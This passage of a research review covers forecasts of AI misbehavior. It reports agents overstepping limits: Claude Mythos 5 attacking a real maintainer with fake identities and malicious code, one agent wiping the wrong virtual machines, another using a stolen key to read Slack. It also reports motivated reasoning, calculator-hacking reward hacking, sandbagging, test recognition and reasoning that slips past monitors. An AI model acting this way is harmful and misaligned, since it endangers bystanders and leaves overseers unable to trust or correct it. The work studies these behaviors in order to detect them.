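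### Larger models and further training

The leading models did not predict their own behavior detectably better than the small ones. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, their self-forecasts from a description scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest advantage is still possible. Given the exact items, the leading models scored 0.36 and the small ones 0.32. Where reasoning improved these self-forecasts, it also improved forecasts about AI agents in general.

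The comparison omits all the agentic tests because a correlation needs some variation, and some leading models hardly ever misbehaved in them. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in 480 runs of the agentic misalignment scenarios at either reasoning setting. The scores therefore provide no information about rare misbehavior in the safest models, where a forecast that takes little compute would be most useful to a safety team. Those models may also have recognized that they were in a test.

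Training can improve self-forecasts, but it can also change the behavior being forecast. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on records of how much more often a model affirms a behavior when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no", a habit that varies a lot between models. All four became better at predicting this habit in themselves, but the training shifted the habit by about 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B and 5 in Gemma-4-31B. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts correlated more strongly with its old behavior (0.95) than with its new behavior (0.85). A second round of training on the new behavior could change the behavior again.

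The researchers also repeated the kind of training used in *Looking Inward*. It raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting features of single answers from 45.8% to 73.6%, but barely changed its forecasts of how often it would behave in certain ways, where the correlation went from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a network computes the features of its next answer while it reads the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report them, but that no single computation contains a rate over many situations. If they are right, success at predicting single answers is poor evidence that a model can describe its general tendencies.

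### Watching models in invented scenarios

The researchers also had the models act out scenarios instead of asking them how they would behave. GPT-5.5 read a description of each condition and wrote 25 short scenarios to match. The model under test acted out each one twice, and a third model counted how often the tested model misbehaved. This was the most expensive method in the study, and its average score was only 0.14.

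The exception was agentic misalignment, where it scored 0.56, better than every other method. The 95% interval, based on seven models, was 0.46 to 0.68, and the researchers had not tuned anything on this test. When GPT-5.5 also saw the original scenarios, the score fell to 0.27. GPT-5.5 copied their format, an email inbox, but usually left out the pressure that had led models to misbehave. In one original scenario, models had let a person die in up to 85% of runs, but they behaved well in nearly all the copies.

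As with the Sokoban rollouts, the accuracy of the forecast depended on the quality of the artificial world. Here the world had to reproduce the dilemma, not just realistic surroundings. A correlation of 0.56 shows only that the method ranked the conditions fairly well. The rates it predicted were 11 percentage points too low on average over all nine tests.

### Intentions stated in the same conversation

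Some of the questions in such studies may be too general. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared questions about the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits, with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. This psychological theory predicts an action from a person's attitudes and intentions toward that particular action. For example, a researcher might ask a model whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a certain card game, rather than whether it is cautious.

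Eleven models answered the questions and then performed a task in the same conversation. For each model, the researchers repeated this under about 54 combinations of settings, such as temperature and the system prompt, and correlated the answers with the behavior. The correlation averaged 0.40 over three tasks, which is within the usual range for people. It was 0.22 for risk-taking in the card game, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty about confidence. No Big Five trait had a correlation above 0.07 with behavior on any of these tasks.

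The models varied widely. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 0.75 over all the tasks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53, so it tended to act against its stated intentions. On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the correlation over all models was −0.59, so the more strongly a model said it intended to avoid stereotypes, the more its answers tended to follow them. The researchers had expected this because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern.

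The questions may also have changed the behavior. A model asked to evaluate a policy, such as avoiding losses, tended to adopt it. The same feedback occurs when the file agent is shown a forecast that it will delete a folder. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link between answers and behavior broke down for most models. It disappeared most clearly for sycophancy, where Blandfort and Pawar had also found almost no correlation when models saw only a description. It remained for implicit bias and partly for honesty. Giving the models detailed personas made their answers more consistent between conversations but did not make their behavior match those answers.

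A company that questions a model before release and then deploys it in new conversations can't count on the higher same-conversation scores. Those scores are more relevant to an agent that states its intentions at the start of a task and still has that statement in its context when it acts. Even then, if the question steers the agent toward its stated intention, it may be more useful as an instruction than as a forecast.

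### Self-ratings after harmful finetuning

Stronger evidence that models can report something about themselves comes from models whose character has changed a great deal. Finetuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it harmful in many unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1 and then retrained the models on good examples. At each stage they measured how harmful the models were and asked them to rate themselves, without showing them any of their own answers. The table gives averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the models trained on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions.

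| Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After training on wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |

Across 15 versions, including some trained on insecure code, the rank correlation between self-rating and harmfulness was 0.79. A model trained to give wrong answers might also answer wrongly about itself. The code models make this explanation less likely, because their self-ratings also rose even though they had learned to write insecure programs, not to answer questions falsely. A further check would be to ask the same models to rate AI systems in general, since the training might have made them view all AI more negatively.

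The retraining results are less encouraging because self-ratings had almost returned to normal while harmfulness was still more than halfway from its original level to its peak. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models. Someone relying on self-ratings would have concluded too early that the retraining had worked. The harmfulness score reflects the worst of ten answers to each provocative prompt, so a self-rating based on typical behavior would naturally be lower, but that doesn't make self-ratings a safer way to check whether retraining has worked.

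These findings are compatible with those of *Strangers to Themselves* because Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed greatly in overall harmfulness, while Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a single model would misbehave. A model's self-rating might show that it is very harmful overall without helping anyone predict when it will do harm.

### Forecasting success and failure

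An agent can also do damage by attempting something it cannot finish, such as a database move that loses half the data. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success before attempting 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most could predict which tasks they would solve somewhat better than chance. Stronger Claude models were steadily less overconfident, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The researchers switched off reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task while estimating its chances.

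In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine work contracts in a row, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of solving each one. A model that believes its chance is 80% expects to earn 60 cents per contract, but if it accepts them all, it will earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their inflated estimates cost them money.

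Experience helped some models more than others. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at predicting which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and still earned about nothing.

The third experiment is the closest to forecasting a working agent. Ten models worked on 499 real software problems and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they would solve, then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, so their AUROC improved at first and later fell below its starting point. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

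Poor self-assessment can also limit a model with harmful goals, because it has to predict which actions will fail and expose it. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a model that deliberately scores below its true ability on a safety test. If it overestimates how many questions it can solve, it will give too many wrong answers on purpose and score noticeably below its target.

Results like these may not hold for newer models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They estimated that 44% of the findings had expired, meaning no more than a fifth of the original effect remained in the newest models. One expired finding was that models abandon correct answers when challenged, which is the behavior in the sycophancy test. Some models may still do this, but a model trained on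 text about older assistants could now overestimate its own sycophancy.

Overconfidence may have changed in a similar way. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, reports quick experiments in which recent models underestimated their overall ability. The models had to estimate their own score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores. Yet Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of the index, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

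This does not directly contradict the earlier results, since a model can underestimate its general ability and still be too optimistic about a particular task. Variengien found that models knew their family but not their version when no system prompt told them. They barely changed their estimates even when they could use the web and run code to test themselves. Most of the changes they did make came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be a newer model.

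Variengien suggests that models learn what they are like mainly from text about earlier systems, and Blandfort and Pawar offer much the same explanation for why the models' forecasts were generic. If so, a new model would be least reliable about whatever sets it apart from older ones. If its developer asks whether it could break into a well-defended network, it may sincerely but wrongly say no because its predecessors could not.

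## What Claude Mythos 5 said and did in a July 2026 security test

A company could ask a model whether an action would be harmful, instead of asking what it will do, and assume that the model won't take any action it calls harmful. A security incident in July 2026 led to an unusually direct test of that assumption.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data, called the flag. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

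In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, where the filters are on. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not find the flag without breaking the rules, although it also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents found and used them.

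During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and said they were part of the exercise. If that mistaken belief caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by returning the model to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. They could do this because agents on long tasks periodically replace the full record of their work with a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from that moment, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was not an authorized target, that the attack would affect real people, and that it would not help the agent reach the flag.

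The researchers then used each edited summary in two ways. In some runs, the model resumed its task for up to 50 turns while another language model made up the replies from its tools, so nothing reached the real internet. These runs were rollouts with a language model as the world model. In others, the researchers asked direct questions about the maintainer and the attack. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels, ranging from zero to 16 clarifications, and counted preparing a harmful action against the maintainer as continuing the attack.

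After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Its behavior did not change, and with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate under that instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

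The edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model had its own earlier plan to follow as well as reasons to drop it. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that limits on a task would often come from the user or the system prompt instead of a summary. A model might take limits from those sources more seriously.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the most extreme case. The other five were Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it so often suspected it was in a simulation.

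The result depended partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Asking about harm may itself lead a model to treat the harm as real.

### Judging an action and forecasting it

The questions were about whether the maintainer was real and whether the attack was in scope, would harm a real person, and would help with the task. None were about what the model would do next, so the experiment did not test self-prediction, and Mythos 5 did not make a false forecast. If asked, it might have said that it would go ahead with the attack anyway.

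Predicting a model's actions from its judgment of harm requires assuming that the model does not do what it judges to be harmful. That assumption failed in the replays of Mythos 5 with all 16 clarifications, where the model attacked every time it called the attack harmful. The answer did not distinguish between models either, since Opus 5.5 also said that the attack would harm a real person but never attacked.

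Researchers could easily add a forecast to this design by giving the model the same summary and asking whether it will submit the code. They would have little reason to expect a reliable answer, given how much the models in *Strangers to Themselves* understated their harmful behavior, but the answer would show whether Mythos 5 can foresee an action that it also condemns.

A correct judgment fails to predict restraint partly because the question makes the model think about harm, while the task may not. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

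When models did consider the harm, they often found reasons to dismiss it. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models made about whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model tested. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was a planted AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that no legitimate exercise would depend on attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. Here it assumed that the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question.

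All the invalid arguments the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task. They say their evidence for this cause is indirect because they had no access to training details.

Mythos 5's judgment also changed during the attack. The researchers questioned it after every turn of the 25 runs with all the clarifications. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it find the flag. New evidence does not seem to explain the change. A language model reviewed the tool results and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, evidence for a link in one, and no evidence either way in six. So even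 an answer that is honest and correct at the start of a task may soon stop being accurate.

This is a problem for forecasters that read an agent's reasoning. In CAPE-Bench, text monitors did well just before a violation because the agent had usually explained what it was about to do. An agent that has convinced itself its target is fake will write a harmless-sounding explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, in a separate incident, Anthropic found that its own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the behavior for this reason. The CAPE-Bench probe might also miss such behavior, since it seems to detect whether the agent believes an action is unauthorized.

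### When a stated choice does predict the action

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, asked a different question. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open-weight model, conflicts in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. In the simplest version, the model had to answer with a single letter, one for the harmful action and one for refusing and losing the goal. Before choosing a letter, a language model computes a score for each, called a logit. The difference gives the probability of choosing harm:

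p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = logit(harm) − logit(refusal)

They also asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and turned many such comparisons into one scale of importance and one of severity. The scales matched the direction of 99% of the model's comparisons between goals and 98% of those between harms. The researchers then predicted d for conflicts they had held back, using a simple sum:

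d ≈ a + b × (importance of the goal) − c × (severity of the harm)

This explained over half of the variation. It also shows that a model's judgment of harm isn't enough to predict its choice. Suppose d is −1, so the model chooses harm 27% of the time. If a more important goal adds 2 to d, the model will choose harm 73% of the time, even though its judgment of the harm hasn't changed. Mythos 5 may have weighed the maintainer against the flag in a similar way, but nobody has measured its preferences like this.

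To see whether the choice carried over into action, Jaipersaud and Creager had the model make a tool call after choosing, and split the rate of harmful calls into two parts:

P(harmful call) = P(chooses harm) × P(harmful call | chose harm) + P(refuses) × P(harmful call | refused)

With perfect carry-over, the two conditional probabilities would be 1 and 0. The model's single-letter choice predicted its tool call almost perfectly.

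The conditions there were much easier than in the Mythos 5 test, where the result looks like the opposite. The model chose what to do instead of judging whether it was harmful, and it had all the facts in a few lines. The tool call came right after the choice, whereas Mythos 5 had up to 50 turns in which to find reasons to continue. Kocielnik and colleagues likewise found that stated intentions predicted behavior better within a single conversation than across separate ones.

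The link weakened as the tests became more like an agent's work. Adding a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse, but the conflicts' ranking by risk stayed roughly the same. The model took harmful actions more often when it had to respond with a tool call instead of free text, and less often when it had to discover the conflict by searching a mailbox. The more it had to discover, the less often it acted harmfully. A forced choice might therefore help a safety team decide which situations to test first, but it would not show them how often the model would act harmfully.

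The low rates in the searching tasks came mostly from runs in which the model never settled the conflict either way. Jaipersaud and Creager distinguish these runs from refusals by writing the harm rate as the share of runs that reach a decision, multiplied by the share of those decisions that are harmful. One agent might reach a decision in 20% of runs and choose harm in half of them, while another always decides and chooses harm 10% of the time. Both have a harm rate of 10%, but if the first agent becomes capable enough to always reach a decision, its rate could rise to 50%.

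### Why newer models attacked less

AISI's investigators found a similar problem when they built 100 new simulated scenarios to measure how common such attacks were. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a security challenge, and the investigators recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model did not go through with it, they also classified the main reasons it gave in its reasoning.

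| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
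| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it met or expected an obstacle, and it might attack if there were none. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

Several models that almost never delivered an attack here, including Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, often continued one in the replays. The most likely explanation is that in the replays, the model learned from its summary that it had already begun to act against the maintainer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) similarly reports that recognizing harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. A forecast of attack risk made at the start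 of a task could therefore be much too low once the agent has taken a first wrong step.

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5 in these scenarios. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the later models were cautious because they recognized a test. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. When asked afterward what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. The later models did both much more often.

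The stated reasons don't establish the model's motive, because a model that cares about the maintainer and one trying to pass a test could both write that the attack is out of scope. If a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but attacks in 10% of the runs it takes to be real, testers will measure a 1% attack rate. If it never suspects a test in real use, it would attack in 10% of those runs.

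Suspicion can also raise the measured rate, because a model that thinks its target is fake may attack more readily than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior as important evidence when a model suspects its target is fake, because Mythos 5 had said that its targets were simulated when they were real people.

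Anthropic's audits, which cover many kinds of behavior, suggest that recognizing tests affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the figures. Tools that examine a model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a particular choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether that awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

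## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior rates before release

AISI's investigators invented their scenarios, so the attack rates apply only to similar situations. Some models also recognized the scenarios as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes deployment simulation, a method that OpenAI uses to reduce both problems. A new model continues real conversations that users had with the previous model, and OpenAI uses the results to forecast rates of misbehavior, such as how many of the new model's next 100,000 replies will contain a lie about what its tools did.

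### How the method works

The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation just after one of the user's messages and discard what follows. The new model then reads the remaining text and writes the next reply, which the user never sees. For example, if a user received a spreadsheet formula and wrote back that it gave an error, the new model would reply to that complaint.

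An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking. For each kind the researchers want to track, old or new, they set fixed instructions for a grader, a language model that labels whether each reply shows the behavior. The forecast is the share of replies labeled as showing it. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations to see how accurate the forecasts were.

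The sample comes from real use, so it has roughly the right mix of cases, which is necessary for forecasting a rate. The real user wrote every message before the cut, so nobody has to simulate the user. The simulation stops after one reply, so errors can't build up from step to step as they do when a robot policy acts inside a video model. But it can miss harm that develops over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

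Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all lies in both sets of conversations, the forecast can match the measured rate while the true rate is twice as high.

### The test on the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so the forecasts apply to fairly ordinary chat.

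OpenAI tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven cover harmful or forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the others cover dishonesty, such as a model claiming to have finished work it has not done.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered the main forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

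To measure accuracy, the researchers mostly used a ratio:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

The error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. To avoid dividing by zero when a category has no events, the researchers first smooth each rate to (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of events and N is the number of replies. The ratio suits rare events because being off by 5 per 100,000 matters much more when the actual rate is 2 per 100,000 than when it is 300. However, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor get the same error, though a safety team would usually worry more about underestimates.

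### Direction and size of the changes

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5. Deployment simulation did well at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common, which may be what a developer mainly wants to know. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used for release decisions. Its prompts are real ones that made earlier models misbehave, and they cover nine categories of forbidden content. Over three releases, the rate in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and Challenging Prompts in seven.

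Three of the six failures of Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without that category, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. The simulation's one failure was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

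Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. A high correlation is easy to get, because some kinds of misbehavior are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2's rates.

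That assumption of no change was one of the baselines the researchers had registered. They scored the comparison by how probable each forecast made the observed count:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and lower scores are better. Deployment simulation scored better than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, so the test did not support the claim that simulating a release gives better forecasts. An earlier version of the analysis gave a p-value of 0.20, but a copying error had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was.

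The table gives six of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of the forecast | Error if no change assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
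| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The method's best result was its forecast for lying about tools, which correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The average score was poor mainly because of two categories, fabricated facts and calculator hacking. If either category were excluded, the averages would have been close or would have favored the simulation.

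Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation, because the no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor in all of those categories. The simulation was more accurate in only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change this much.

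The simulation also estimated the rates better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not count this as confirmation of their registered hypothesis because they corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction made those estimates more accurate.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it has searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behavior that earns reward in training but isn't what the reward was meant to encourage. A user who believes the model has searched may trust an answer that no source supports.

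This behavior is the only significant new kind of misbehavior that the researchers know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Their audit detected it in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, even though the old conversations came from a model that did not have it. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before release. But this was one fairly common behavior, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit, so the result is limited evidence that an audit would find others.

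OpenAI's simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, reports that a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking. OpenAI had changed the simulation by then, but after such a large underestimate, that result is weak evidence until real conversations confirm it.

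### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulation does not reproduce how the model runs in the real product, or because users' conversations change after release. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue both older conversations and ones from after its own release. Any difference between its simulated and real replies in the newer conversations comes from the simulation, because the conversations are of the same kind. The change in conversations explains any difference between its simulated replies to the older set and to the newer one.

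The two errors multiply. Suppose the model misbehaves 5 times per 100,000 in old conversations, 8 times in simulated new ones and 20 times in real use. The real rate is then 4 times the rate in old conversations, with a factor of 1.6 from the change in conversations and 2.5 from the imperfect simulation. The errors can also partly cancel, if one raises the estimate and the other lowers it.

The imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. By that estimate, the simulation alone must have understated calculator hacking at least eightfold. The researchers suspect this happened mainly because they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected.

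This is encouraging, since a developer can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's simulated release of a model already in use had a median error of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for other misbehavior. But the change also meant that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the old and new versions of the simulation did not give comparable rates.

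Changes in conversations may matter more than the comparison suggests. In the typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Some of this weekly variation came from OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions during the release. The researchers had drawn old conversations from a long period, and they now think conversations from the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts.

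### Whether the model recognizes a test

A model may behave better when it treats a conversation as a possible test, so Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of tests in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model label each conversation as a test or not. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

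| Measure | Real conversations | Deployment simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The range in the second row covers only tests of alignment, because the model never mentioned an alignment test during tests of ability. The separate copy relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

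All three rates are slightly lower in the simulation than in real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the difference to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last looked at it, which can make a model suspect it is being tested. These differences are much smaller than the gap between either kind of conversation and a conventional test. So for chat, test recognition is probably a minor source of error in these forecasts.

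### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. The new model can't use the live systems because it could cause the damage being forecast. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' outputs, as AISI did when it replayed the Mythos 5 attack.

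The researchers tried this with about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees. The simulating model had the tool outputs from the original task and a copy of the code from that time, in which it could run commands. It could also search a database of past tool calls and their results, and it had read-only access to network services. To measure realism, the researchers showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids. When the simulator had them all, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

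Simulated tool results can be wrong even when a judge can't tell the difference. The record of the original task also helps less when the new model takes a different path, which is when a forecast would be most useful. MuZero's world model had a similar weakness for moves that the agent rarely made. As a more direct check, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on tasks it had actually done, and the simulated and real rates of misbehavior agreed roughly within the margins of error.

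OpenAI has since used simulated tools to forecast severe misbehavior by its own coding agents. It grades severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and level 4 means the action is part of a broader misaligned plan. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that it found a rise of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. In one real case, a user authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and wiped work on them.

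The agreement is some of the best evidence that such forecasts can work for dangerous actions. But this was not a pure forecast, because some of the starting conversations came from employees already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's runs at level 3 and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. In one flagged run, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

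Astra's reasoning also mentioned being evaluated more often, in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. The last figure isn't directly comparable because the original tasks came from several models. Among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, so these mentions do not explain its advantage.

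Astra's suspicions could still make the forecast too low. If Astra behaved perfectly in the 9.6% of runs where it voiced suspicion, and behaved as it would in real use in the rest, the simulated rate would be about 10% below the real one. Suspicions it did not voice would add to the error. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and puts less incriminating information in it. The monitor relies on that reasoning to identify misbehavior, so flags may have fallen partly because Astra's misbehavior was harder to see.

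### Forecasts from public conversations

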